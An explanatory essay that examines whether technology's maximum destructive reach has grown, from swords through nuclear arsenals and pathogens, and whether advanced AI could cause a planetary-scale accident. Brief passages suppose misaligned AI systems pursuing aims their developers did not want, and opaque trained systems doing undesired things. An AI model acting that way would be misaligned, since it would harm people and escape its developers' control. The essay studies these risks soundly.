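# Is the destructive reach of technology growing, and could advanced AI cause a planetary-scale accident?

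## What is the argument from past technologies to an AI catastrophe?

The most harm that a single technology can do has grown over history. A fire can burn down a village, and a large nuclear arsenal can destroy a country. Some scientists and philosophers think that as tools become more powerful, the worst of them can do more damage. They infer that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will continue this trend, and that a mistake with it could harm the whole planet. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work and can carry out long tasks on its own.

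### Reach, harm and accident

The destructive reach of a technology is the greatest harm it could do in one event or one connected process, even if it has never done so. Maximum destructive reach is the largest reach among all the technologies available at a given time. Realised harm is the deaths and damage a technology has actually caused. Cars kill more than a million people a year, but a single crash rarely kills more than a handful, so their realised harm is large and their reach is small. Hydrogen bombs have caused little harm because no country has ever used one in war, but their reach is among the largest of anything people have built.

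The phrase "one connected process" covers harms that spread, such as a virus that escapes and infects a continent, but not ten thousand unrelated car crashes.

An accident here means harm that nobody in charge of the technology intended. It can come from a hidden flaw, a breakdown, a misjudgement or an unforeseen side effect. The leak of a virus from a laboratory is an accident, unlike its release by terrorists. A nuclear war that begins with a false alarm also counts, since the leaders on both sides wanted to avoid it. So does harm from a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not want. Even if the system follows a plan consistently, the harm is an accident because the people in charge never intended it.

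Planetary-scale harm is harm that reaches most of the world's people, however severe it is. Damage to the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that filters out ultraviolet light, affects everyone on Earth but need not kill many of them. The 1918 influenza spread almost everywhere and was far deadlier. It killed 1 to 5 per cent of the world's population, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a research review (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025).

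*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines "civilizational devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts for over a decade. With a little over eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths. Other writers use much lower thresholds. One definition that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites puts a global catastrophe at ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage. The 1918 influenza met that threshold but fell well short of Bostrom's. Two people who both warn of a "catastrophe" from AI may therefore have in mind death tolls that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

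### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the argument looks like this:

1. The maximum destructive reach of technology has risen as technology has become more powerful.
2. Advanced AI will be among the most powerful technologies that people have ever made.
3. So its destructive reach will probably match or exceed that of earlier technologies.
4. Powerful technologies have accidents.
5. So a planetary-scale accident with advanced AI is plausible.

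Step 1 is a historical claim that measurement can support or undermine. Step 2 is partly conceptual, because a system that can do most intellectual work can do the work by which people invent everything else, and it is hard to see how that would not count as powerful. The definition does not settle whether or when anyone will build such a system.

The main induction is in step 3, which treats earlier powerful technologies as a reference class, the set of past cases used to predict a new one. Like any induction, it can go wrong if the past cases are too few or if the new case differs from them in an important way. It also relies on two senses of "powerful". In step 2 the word means good at bringing about what people want, while the trend in step 1 concerns harm. Vaccines, for example, are very powerful in the useful sense but have little destructive reach. Step 3 therefore needs a reason to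 think that usefulness and danger grow together.

Step 4 also generalises from experience, though its core is the conceptual point that people who operate things they only partly understand will sometimes get results they did not intend. But step 4 is weaker than step 5 requires. A technology that could devastate the world, and that has accidents, may still be unable to devastate the world *by accident*. Nuclear weapons, for example, have had accidents, but none has caused anywhere near the destruction that the arsenals could cause.

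An accidental village fire can be as destructive as a deliberate one, because the flames spread in the same way whether a cook or an arsonist lit them. An accident with a nuclear arsenal can approach the harm of deliberate use only if one mistake can set off a large part of the arsenal, which is why a false alarm is more serious than an accidentally dropped bomb. Anyone applying the argument to AI has to show how a single failure could grow until it did a large share of the harm the technology can do. Whether this could happen is probably the most important disagreement about the argument, and the five steps on their own do not settle it.

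### Worth guarding against, or likely?

"Plausible" in step 5 can be read modestly or ambitiously. On the modest reading, a planetary-scale accident with AI is likely enough to be worth some effort to prevent. Martin Rees, a British astronomer who has written about global risks for more than two decades, defends precautions on this basis. *Existential Risks*, his 2014 conference paper, compares them to fire insurance on a house, for which people pay a substantial premium even though they do not expect a fire. Rees likewise thought that the worst scenarios probably would not happen.

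As a hypothetical example, if an accident that just meets Bostrom's death toll of 1.2 billion has a one in a thousand chance of occurring, the expected loss is 1.2 million lives, roughly a year's road deaths worldwide. A precaution that halved the chance would save 600,000 lives in expectation, and most people would consider that worth a good deal of money. But if the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is about one life. Even the modest reading therefore needs some evidence that the probability is not extremely small.

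Rees replies that people have lived with these hazards too briefly to take comfort from having survived them, and that "the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable". This is a fair warning against complacency, but it gives no reason to think the probability is high, since unfamiliar events are not necessarily likely either.

The ambitious reading is that such a catastrophe is likely, or at least likely enough to alarm anyone. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) put the chance that humanity loses its whole future this century at about one in six from all causes, compared with roughly 1 per cent for the last century. He also said that nobody can know such figures precisely, because nobody can run the experiment a thousand times. The five steps don't produce a number of this kind, which requires separate judgements about each danger.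 A person can therefore accept the whole argument and still think Ord's figure is far too high.

ÓhÉigeartaigh's review calls it "likely" that further breakthroughs will enable more devastating weapons, but only "possible" that new science and technology will bring a risk of accidental disaster.

### Von Neumann and the size of the Earth

The part of the argument about the trend is at least seventy years old. John von Neumann (1955) offered a mechanism for the trend in *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for *Fortune* magazine. He was a mathematician who had contributed to the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos and was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

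Von Neumann began by observing that the Industrial Revolution had supplied cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication, all of which speed up large operations. He thought that people mostly used the extra speed to do bigger things in the same time, rather than to finish sooner, because human reaction times and habits set the tempo of most activities. Companies, armies and states came to act over larger areas. While there was room to expand, expansion absorbed the strains that new technology created. The size of the Earth limits this kind of growth, and he believed that the world had nearly reached that limit.

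As a military example, he wrote that by 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe had become too small as military units, and only Russia could suffer a major setback without collapsing. Better aircraft and communications might have made any country too small after 1945, even without the atomic bomb. He expected that nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

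Von Neumann's boldest example was peaceful intervention in the climate, which he expected within a few decades. People could, for instance, melt ice by spreading thin layers of coloured matter on it, at a cost comparable to that of building the railways. He reckoned that about five eruptions like that of Krakatoa in 1883 would throw up enough dust to cool the world by some six degrees Fahrenheit. The knowledge needed to improve the climate would also let people use it as a weapon, and measures in one region could critically affect another a quarter of the way round the globe.

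From cases like this he argued for the link that step 3 depends on, that dangerous techniques are either useful themselves or closely related to useful ones, and that greater usefulness can bring greater instability. He concluded that banning a few especially nasty inventions will not help, because nobody can separate the harmful parts of technology from the rest for long. The claim has obvious exceptions, such as vaccines, but it fits energy and chemistry well. It also fits any technology that is useful because it can be applied to almost everything, as advanced AI would be.

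His forecasts were less accurate. Deliberate climate control has not arrived, and neither has the nearly free energy he thought possible within a few decades, but the mechanism does not depend on his timetable.

Von Neumann's essay offers limited support for a claim about AI accidents. It is mainly about the area that a technology affects, and it doesn't estimate how many people would die. Von Neumann also expressly set accidents aside, writing that the crisis "does not arise from accidental events or human errors" but is inherent in how technology relates to geography and to political organisation. Anyone who cites him in support of a planet-wide accident is therefore adding a step to his argument.

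### How accidents entered the argument

Others soon warned that a catastrophe could be unintended, first in the case of nuclear war. In remarks collected by Carnegie Endowment (2003), President John F. Kennedy warned in July 1961 that if either side misjudged the other's intentions, the result could be more devastation in several hours than all the wars in history had caused. That same year he said that every person on Earth lived under a nuclear sword of Damocles, hanging by a thread that could be cut "by accident or miscalculation or by madness".

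Kennedy's fear concerned a few governments, and Rees extended it to individuals. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (Times Higher Education, 2003), he imagined a world in which millions of people each had a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, so that one person's error could kill everybody. He doubted that the world would ever get that far, because such an unstable situation might collapse long before then, like a house of cards.

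His 2014 paper describes a less exotic mechanism. People increasingly depend on electricity grids, air traffic control, international finance and just-in-time delivery, and malfunctions in such networks can cascade around the world. Large cities would soon stop functioning without electricity, and supermarket shelves would empty in a couple of days if supply chains broke. This partly closes the gap between steps 4 and 5, because a small failure can become a large one in a connected world. In the abstract of *Catastrophic Risks*, a lecture later that year, Rees (2014) named advanced AI alongside biotechnology and geo-engineering as a source of unintended consequences for a globally linked society.

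Ord's version, in *The Precipice* (2020), focuses on the people who hold the power. He dates the decisive change to 1945, when humans first became powerful enough that they might plausibly end the human story. He credits the astronomer Carl Sagan with the idea that humanity has become powerful faster than it has become wise, and adds that humanity lacks the maturity and coordination to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took up the same theme in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether its institutions are mature enough to use it.

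The physicist Max Tegmark has given perhaps the most direct statement of the argument. In a VentureBeat interview, *Physicist Max Tegmark on the promise and pitfalls of artificial intelligence*, he described a progression from rocks and sticks through nuclear weapons and biotechnology to extremely powerful AI, and said that at some point mistakes stop being acceptable. An earlier NHPR article, *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us* (2017), gives his reason. People can learn from mistakes only while the mistakes are small enough to survive, as they did when they invented the fire extinguisher after misusing fire and the seat belt after crashing cars.

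Tegmark's reasoning assumes that the first serious mistake with advanced AI could be enormous. If smaller accidents of the same kind come first, and people pay attention to them, they could still learn from those accidents as they did with earlier technologies.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom reaches a similar worry without appealing to a trend. He compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many balls but no black one yet. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since nobody has been especially careful about what to draw. People also cannot un-invent a technology once they have invented it.

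The argument relies on repeated draws. If each draw has a small, independent probability *p* of being black, the chance of at least one black ball in *n* draws is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. With *p* at one in a thousand, a thousand draws give a chance of about 63 per cent. Bostrom assigns no value to *p*, and it might be zero. His argument does not need the balls to get darker over time, so a person who rejects the historical trend in step 1 could still worry about drawing a black ball.

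Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb to show that a black ball is conceivable. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Scientists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of metal, two sheets of glass and a battery had been enough, which nothing Szilard knew in 1933 ruled out. The method would have leaked despite bans on physics research, and nobody could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Among the millions of people able to destroy a city, some would have done it.

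In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) adds a case in which the village fire itself becomes a black ball. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains under a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants hardly know what fire is. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide down and take oxygen from it. Once somebody understands enough chemistry to light the sand, the fire can spread as far as the sand does. The example also shows that destructive reach depends on a technology's surroundings as well as the technology itself, and that the people who live there may have no way of telling beforehand whether a spark will be harmless or catastrophic.

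Bostrom's formal claim, the vulnerable world hypothesis, is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make civilizational devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have very varied motives, a few of them apocalyptic. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen proposes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if the world stays as it is. He says he assumed something like it for most of his life and has begun to doubt it. There is little evidence for either hypothesis,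 and they differ mostly over science that has not yet been discovered.

The urn gives only partial support to a claim about accidents. Most of the dangers Bostrom describes result from people's choices: lone fanatics use weapons that are easy to make, states have an incentive to strike first, or many people each pollute a little. Only his separate category of technologies that devastate civilization inadvertently is directly relevant to step 5.

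### The short arguments about AI

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has summarized each argument for concern in a few lines and included objections to most of them. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) is the most readable version. An existential risk here means a threat of human extinction or of a drastic and lasting loss of human influence over the future, so these arguments have to show more than planetary-scale harm.

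The argument from *large impacts* has two premises: AI will have very large effects relative to the scale of human society, and large effects generally raise the chance of large risks. It began as a claim about priorities. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) concluded only that advanced AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence ("x-risk" means existential risk). The page credits the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Richard Ngo. Ngo's weaker form of the argument compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, and he reports Garfinkel's caution that people may have no useful way to steer an event, even an enormous one.

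AI Impacts objects that the link between size and risk is only a rule of thumb. It also objects that the size of a "development" depends on how much one groups together, since "AI" covers many technologies and any large group of technologies will have large effects. Grace and Young give the example of electricity. Ending its production would change the world enormously, yet nobody treats electricity companies as an existential risk. This example works better against a claim about extinction than against a claim about planetary-scale accidents, because the failure of electricity grids is the sort of accident that Rees worries about.

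The argument from *catastrophic accidents* is the closest to step 5. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* argues that advanced AI will speed up the discovery of powerful technologies, and that the prevalence of very powerful technologies raises the risk of catastrophic accidents. Such an accident could be the leak of a pathogen that AI helped to design, even if no AI system malfunctioned. This makes step 3 easier to accept, because AI could then have planetary reach through the technologies it helps people invent.

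The page gives an objection to the broader claim that AI will hasten dangerous inventions, but none to this argument in particular. The objection is that the same extra brainpower should also hasten protective inventions. Grace and Young add that technologies catastrophic enough to threaten extinction may not be feasible soon, even with advanced AI, and that developing a dangerous technology does not make its deployment highly likely. The last point matters more for weapons than for accidents, since a pathogen can escape from a laboratory even if nobody there meant to deploy it.

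The argument from *powerful black boxes* concerns systems that nobody fully understands. Engineers have mostly built things by understanding the relevant mechanisms. Developers of current AI instead start with a random system and repeatedly adjust it towards the behaviour they want, so they do not know how the finished system works. Such a system is more likely to do something undesired, and if it is powerful, the consequences may be catastrophic. Grace and Young reply that people have often used and improved biological products without deeply understanding how they work. They add that doctors use some drugs whose mechanisms they do not fully know, but only after cautious trials. This suggests that not knowing how something works is tolerable when people can first test it on a small scale.

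The more damaging objection is that the argument may not show how large the harm would be. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, an earlier version from June 2024, observes that the black-box argument gives a reason to expect unusually high risk but doesn't address the scale of the effect. An opaque system might fail often and only ever do local damage. The accident argument has the same weakness, since even a rise from one in a billion to two in a billion "raises the risk". The only part of the case for a planet-wide AI accident that might address size is the historical growth of destructive reach in step 1.

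## Has the maximum destructive reach of technology grown?

No single set of figures tracks destructive reach through history, so the answer depends on what one measures. Several measures are far higher than they were two centuries ago: the energy in a kilogram of explosive, the number of soldiers a weapon could disable in an hour, the distance it can travel, and the deaths a whole arsenal could cause. But they rose at different times, and the arsenals countries have ready to use are much smaller than in the 1980s.

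### Explosive power per kilogram

Explosive power for a given weight has risen most sharply. According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), nobody had made an explosive twice as strong as TNT by 1940. The best explosive was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT in 1945 and about 5 million times as strong by 1960.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures the 1945 jump in explosive strength in years of earlier progress. It assumes that strength grew by a constant percentage each year from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene, the strongest explosive before the atomic bomb. At that rate, reaching the strength of Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, would have taken about 7,000 years.

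A calculation with rounded numbers shows why the figure is so large. If explosives became three and a half times stronger in the eleven centuries between early gunpowder and the 1940s, each further multiplication by three and a half would take another eleven centuries at that pace. Going from just under twice the strength of TNT to 4,500 times its strength would take just over six such multiplications, or roughly 7,000 years. The result depends on the curve, but AI Impacts still got more than 3,000 years when it used a straight line or left out the earliest gunpowder figure.

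The cause was the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Grace points out that engineers had no intermediate explosives to work through. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first detonation. She notes that even if bombs had improved gradually over those years, each year's improvement would have equaled about a thousand years of progress at the old rate. Experience with chemical explosives was a poor guide. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, predicted that the bomb would never go off and said he spoke as an expert in explosives.

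The first nuclear weapons do not appear to have made explosive power cheaper. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, and enough ammonium nitrate to release the same energy cost about $5,600. Early atomic bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to produce, or $111,000 including development. The comparison is rough, partly because the conventional prices cover only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb.

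Nuclear explosive power became much cheaper after 1945. A 2013 US plan for 3,000 weapons works out at about $400 a ton. For the B83, a large American hydrogen bomb, Nielsen calculates about $8 a ton in 2023 dollars, including development. That is more than a thousand times cheaper than TNT in 1920. The sudden change in 1945 was in how much destruction one aircraft could carry. The later fall in cost helped make very large arsenals affordable.

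### From the sword to the hydrogen bomb

Energy is only a proxy for harm, since a weapon also has to reach people and hit them. The US Army commissioned a comparison that takes this into account, *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), from the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, a group of military historians. Its director, the retired colonel Trevor Dupuy, gave each weapon an index:

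*index = strikes per hour × targets per strike × share of hits that disable × range factor × accuracy × reliability*

The range factor is 1 + √*r*, where *r* is the effective range in thousands of yards. A longbow, for example, has 100 shots an hour, one target per shot, a 0.3 chance that a hit disables the target, a range factor of 1.5 (for 250 yards), accuracy of 0.8 and reliability of 0.95. Multiplying these gives 34. For tanks and aircraft, Dupuy added up the scores of the weapons on board, multiplied by the square root of the speed and added a bonus for surviving hits. For nuclear weapons, he counted the people who would fit inside the area of effective blast, ignoring heat and radiation.

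| Weapon | Lethality index |
|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 20 |
| Longbow | 34 |
| 17th-century musket | 19 |
| 18th-century flintlock | 47 |
| 18th-century 12-pounder cannon | 3,970 |
| US Army rifle, 1903 | 778 |
| First World War machine gun | 12,730 |
| French 75 mm field gun | 340,000 |
| Second World War fighter-bomber | 3,037,900 |
| 20-kiloton nuclear bomb | 48,550,000 |
| 1-megaton nuclear bomb | 661,500,000 |

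Scores on this scale show almost no trend for most of recorded history. A musket of the 1600s scores no higher than a sword. Scores begin to rise steeply with eighteenth-century artillery. The largest step between field guns came with the explosive shell, when the French 75 mm gun scored nearly ninety times as much as the old 12-pounder. The 20-kiloton bomb scores only sixteen times as much as the fighter-bomber. On this scale, the bomb continued a rise that was already under way in 1945, although it was a sudden jump in energy per kilogram.

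Part of the difference arises because the area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its energy. The radius grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with the two-thirds power. A megaton is fifty times the energy of 20 kilotons but destroys only about 13.6 times the area (50^(2/3)), which is also the ratio between the last two rows of the table. Another part comes from Dupuy's method, which overstates the destructiveness of guns. He assumed that machine guns fired for an hour with unlimited ammunition, and compared the result with a single nuclear explosion.

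Dupuy acknowledged that many of his inputs were guesses. He also assumed that each targeted soldier occupied only four square feet, so a megaton bomb could disable 661 million people only if they stood shoulder to shoulder beneath it. Real armies spread out as weapons improved, and their casualty rates fell. The index therefore measures something close to destructive reach under artificial conditions and is a poor guide to actual harm. The main report lists eighteen major advances in lethality, from the Macedonian pike of about 359 BC to the atomic bomb. It concludes that only the bomb's invention changed the balance of power by itself. The other advances needed new tactics before they made much difference.

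### Bigger bombs and longer ranges

The Nagasaki bomb had a yield of 0.021 megatons. Sixteen years later the Soviet Union tested the Tsar Bomba at 50 megatons, about 2,400 times as much. The area a bomb can destroy grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield, so the Tsar Bomba could destroy only about 180 times as much area.

Nobody has exploded a larger bomb since 1961. The same rule helps to explain why, since ten warheads of 100 kilotons each destroy about twice the area of a single one-megaton warhead with the same total energy. Better aim also reduced the need for large bombs. The newest American gravity bomb to be deployed in Europe, the B61-12, has a maximum yield of about 50 kilotons. Its guided tail lets it hit targets more accurately with a lower yield, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a survey in the yearbook of the Stockholm International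 Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

Range has risen more steadily. Dupuy used ranges of 20 yards for a javelin, 250 for a longbow, 8,000 for the French field gun and 358,000 (about 330 kilometres) for the German V-2 rocket of 1944. In October 2025 Russia tested the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, over a claimed 14,000 kilometres, though Kristensen and Korda think it is probably years from deployment. No target on Earth is more than about 20,000 kilometres away, so range has almost reached its useful limit, which is the simplest form of von Neumann's point about the size of the Earth. Further increases can add very little to destructive reach, though they might still improve speed or surprise.

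### Famine after a nuclear war

The main way a nuclear war could kill most of the world's people is through famine, which yields and blast areas don't measure. Burning cities produce soot, and if enough of it rises above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out, it can block sunlight for years. Temperatures then drop and harvests fail, even in countries that took no part in the war.

Scientists first modelled this "nuclear winter" in the early 1980s, when the superpowers had already held huge arsenals for about two decades. Their models sharply raised the estimated reach of those existing arsenals.

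In 2022 Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia, as ÓhÉigeartaigh reports. In the US-Russia scenario, a week-long war with 4,400 weapons puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. According to CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia*, the war kills 360 million people directly, and the rest die of starvation. In a smaller scenario, famine kills 255 million.

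Even the larger war would directly kill between 4 and 5 per cent of the world's people, well short of the 15 per cent in Bostrom's definition of civilizational devastation. With famine deaths included, the toll is several times that threshold. So whether nuclear weapons can already devastate civilization, at least as measured by deaths, depends largely on how much soot would rise and how well people could feed themselves afterwards.

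Both points are in dispute. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts Xia's figures with the work of Reisner and colleagues, who predict less soot, spread less widely, and therefore milder effects. The broadest recent assessment is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested. Its committee did no modelling of its own. It examined each step from detonation to fire, smoke, climate, crops and society, and warned that uncertainty accumulates at every step. It found that the least certain steps are the fires and their emissions, and the effects on ecosystems and society.

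The committee also thought that many earlier studies had assumed wars too large for today's arsenals. For future work, it proposed scenarios of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, and one with a single detonation. It considered it more plausible that countries would use around half of their weapons than all of them. The largest war in Xia's study uses more than twice as many weapons as the committee's largest, and slightly more than all countries combined had deployed in January 2026. The size of that war is a fair objection to treating 5 billion as a forecast, but a weaker objection to using it as a measure of reach, which concerns the worst that could happen. A smaller war also would not necessarily be proportionally milder, because once smoke is thick enough, adding more may block little extra sunlight.

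According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, researchers broadly agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the world, but they disagree about whether soot from a nuclear war would get there. Ross observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe effects, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally doubted them. He suspects that institutional interests are partly responsible. Even if he is right, that wouldn't settle how high the smoke would rise, and he accepts that the uncertainties are real.

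Newer work has not settled the matter. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, an August 2026 study, examines another possible harm, but it starts from existing simulations with 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot, so it cannot confirm that a war would produce that much. A United Nations scientific panel will report in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office. For now, an estimate of hundreds of millions of deaths from a large nuclear war looks fairly secure, and billions of deaths are a serious possibility.

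### Agents that copy themselves

None of these scales works for biological agents, because their reach comes from replication. A virus has almost no explosive energy, and its range is wherever its hosts travel. If each infected person infected two others, thirty rounds of infection would turn one case into about a billion, as long as infected people kept meeting others who could catch the virus.

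An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. In the simplest textbook model, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, *z*, satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*), where *R* is the number of people each case infects at the start. With *R* = 2, about 80 per cent of the population catches it. Unlike the harm from a bomb, which depends on how much energy it releases, the final size of the epidemic hardly depends on the size of the first release, so a leak from one laboratory could infect as many people as a deliberate attack.

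The same model gives a rough idea of how deadly a devastating disease would have to be. To kill 15 per cent of the world's people after infecting 80 per cent, it would have to kill about 19 per cent of those who caught it. The share of the world's people killed would be at least three times that of the 1918 influenza. People would also avoid one another and develop vaccines, so the model probably overstates the spread of any disease they noticed in time. Nielsen adds that a pathogen's danger depends on the immunity people already have, so it cannot be determined from the pathogen's chemistry alone.

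Pathogens are hard to place on a historical curve of technology's destructive reach because they were dangerous long before people could manipulate them. The 1918 pandemic virus, for example, emerged without any help from technology. Technology has since allowed people to grow, store and alter pathogens, and aircraft can carry infected people between continents within a day. In principle, a laboratory has had planetary reach ever since it could grow a virus able to cause a pandemic. We cannot tell from past epidemics whether deliberate design could produce something much worse than nature has.

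### Cost and skill

A technology can also become more dangerous because more people can use it. Nielsen uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, immensely destructive methods that would be nearly impossible to govern. Nuclear weapons are closer to being such a recipe than the expense of the first ones suggests. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost more than $20 billion in today's money, but the energy in a kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee that a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to make for someone who already had the plutonium.

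Plutonium has remained the obstacle to building a bomb, and governments control its distribution. Since 1945, the number of nuclear-armed countries has grown from one to nine, and no individual or private group has acquired a nuclear weapon. More than a dozen countries were considering or pursuing the bomb in the late 1970s, and almost all stopped, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*. South Africa built an arsenal and then dismantled it. Adding a kiloton has become far cheaper for countries that already have a weapons industry, but building a first weapon is still expensive.

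Biology has no equally scarce ingredient. Pathogens reproduce themselves, and the tools for reading and writing DNA have become far cheaper. Nielsen quotes Bostrom's advice to think twice before speeding up technologies such as DNA synthesis machines. Making a working virus from a genetic sequence still takes skill.

Cheaper access to a technology does not by itself increase its maximum destructive reach. A virus that could kill a hundred million people has the same reach whether ten laboratories can make it or ten thousand. But with more laboratories, more people could make a mistake with it, so the chance of an accident can rise.

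### Smaller arsenals since the 1980s

The destructive power that countries keep ready for use has fallen substantially. Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* covers 1945 to 2010. It includes only strategic warheads (those meant for use away from the battlefield) that missiles, bombers and submarines could deliver in one strike. The unit is the equivalent megaton, which gives small warheads extra weight because they destroy more per unit of energy.

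The total peaked at more than 15,000 megatons in the early 1980s, enough to destroy over 40 per cent of the world's urban land. By 2010, when the series ends, it had fallen to about 2,500 megatons, enough to destroy almost 7 per cent. The number of warheads also fell, from more than 60,000 in 1986. Few dangerous technologies have been cut back this much, and governments did it deliberately, partly through treaties.

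The decline has slowed and may be reversing. Kristensen and Korda estimate that there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026, slightly fewer than a year earlier. But that total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Military stockpiles, the warheads available for use, rose by about 130 to 9,745. Roughly 90 of the increase came from a higher estimate for Russia, 20 from China, and 10 each from India and North Korea. Kristensen and Korda attribute the higher Russian estimate largely to a reassessment of the country's shorter-range weapons, so the actual growth that year was smaller than 130. They expect stockpiles to keep growing, probably faster.

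New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, ending the exchange of official data that had made such estimates easier. President Trump had turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). In November 2026 the two men met President Xi in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no limits on weapons. The association, which campaigns for disarmament, calls the result "woefully insufficient".

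Warhead counts do not include yields, so they cannot extend the megaton series to 2026. But an arsenal of about 12,000 warheads is far below the peak, and a rise of 130 barely narrows the gap.

### Jumps or a steady climb?

The maximum destructive reach of technology has grown over the long run. Nuclear arsenals could probably kill hundreds of millions of people in a week, which no technology of 1800 could have done. But the growth has been uneven. Dupuy's index barely changes for two thousand years, then rises ten-million-fold in about two centuries. Most of the increase in explosive power per kilogram came between 1940 and 1960, and the largest yield has not grown since 1961.

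Whether maximum destructive reach has fallen since the 1980s depends on whether we count only existing weapons or also those that countries could build. The weapons ready for a first strike could have done much less damage in 2010 than at their peak, because countries chose to keep smaller arsenals. But countries still know how to build the rest, and a determined government could rebuild a larger arsenal within years.

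Computing, communications and medicine have advanced enormously since 1961, but no human-made explosion has exceeded the record set that year. This is evidence against the idea that destructive reach rises in step with technology in general. The record fits better with a pattern in which an occasional discovery opens up a new source of harm, and engineers exploit it until they meet physical limits or lose interest in going further. Biology may be early in such a period, though the evidence for that is much thinner than the evidence on explosives.

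Extending past trends in explosive power has led to both underestimates and overestimates. The pre-war trend would have predicted a bomb as powerful as Fat Man about 7,000 years later than it was built. If the yield of the largest bomb had kept growing at its 1945–1961 rate, a single weapon in 2026 would release as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

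## Has technology already caused planetary-scale harm by accident?

Technology has already caused planetary-scale harm by accident, if "planetary-scale" refers only to how many people a harm reaches. Leaded petrol put a poison into the blood of nearly everyone alive, and in 1977 an influenza virus that probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial spread around the world. No known accident has killed anywhere near 15 per cent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation. The destruction of the ozone layer or a nuclear war set off by a false alarm could have done far more harm, but people stopped both processes in time.

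### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 to replace the poisonous or flammable gases then used in refrigerators. CFCs worked as intended, and they are safe to handle because they react with almost nothing. The same stability lets them drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases their chlorine. A chlorine atom can take an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, transfer it to a free oxygen atom and then react with more ozone. Because the chlorine is not used up, one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

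Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were in use for more than forty years before anyone suspected that they damaged the ozone layer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed the mechanism in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that eventually ended most CFC production.

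According to NASA Earth Observatory, ozone fell by 5 to 6 per cent at middle latitudes. It fell by much more over Antarctica each spring and by very little in the tropics. The extra ultraviolet light causes skin cancers and cataracts, though doctors cannot tell which cases it caused.

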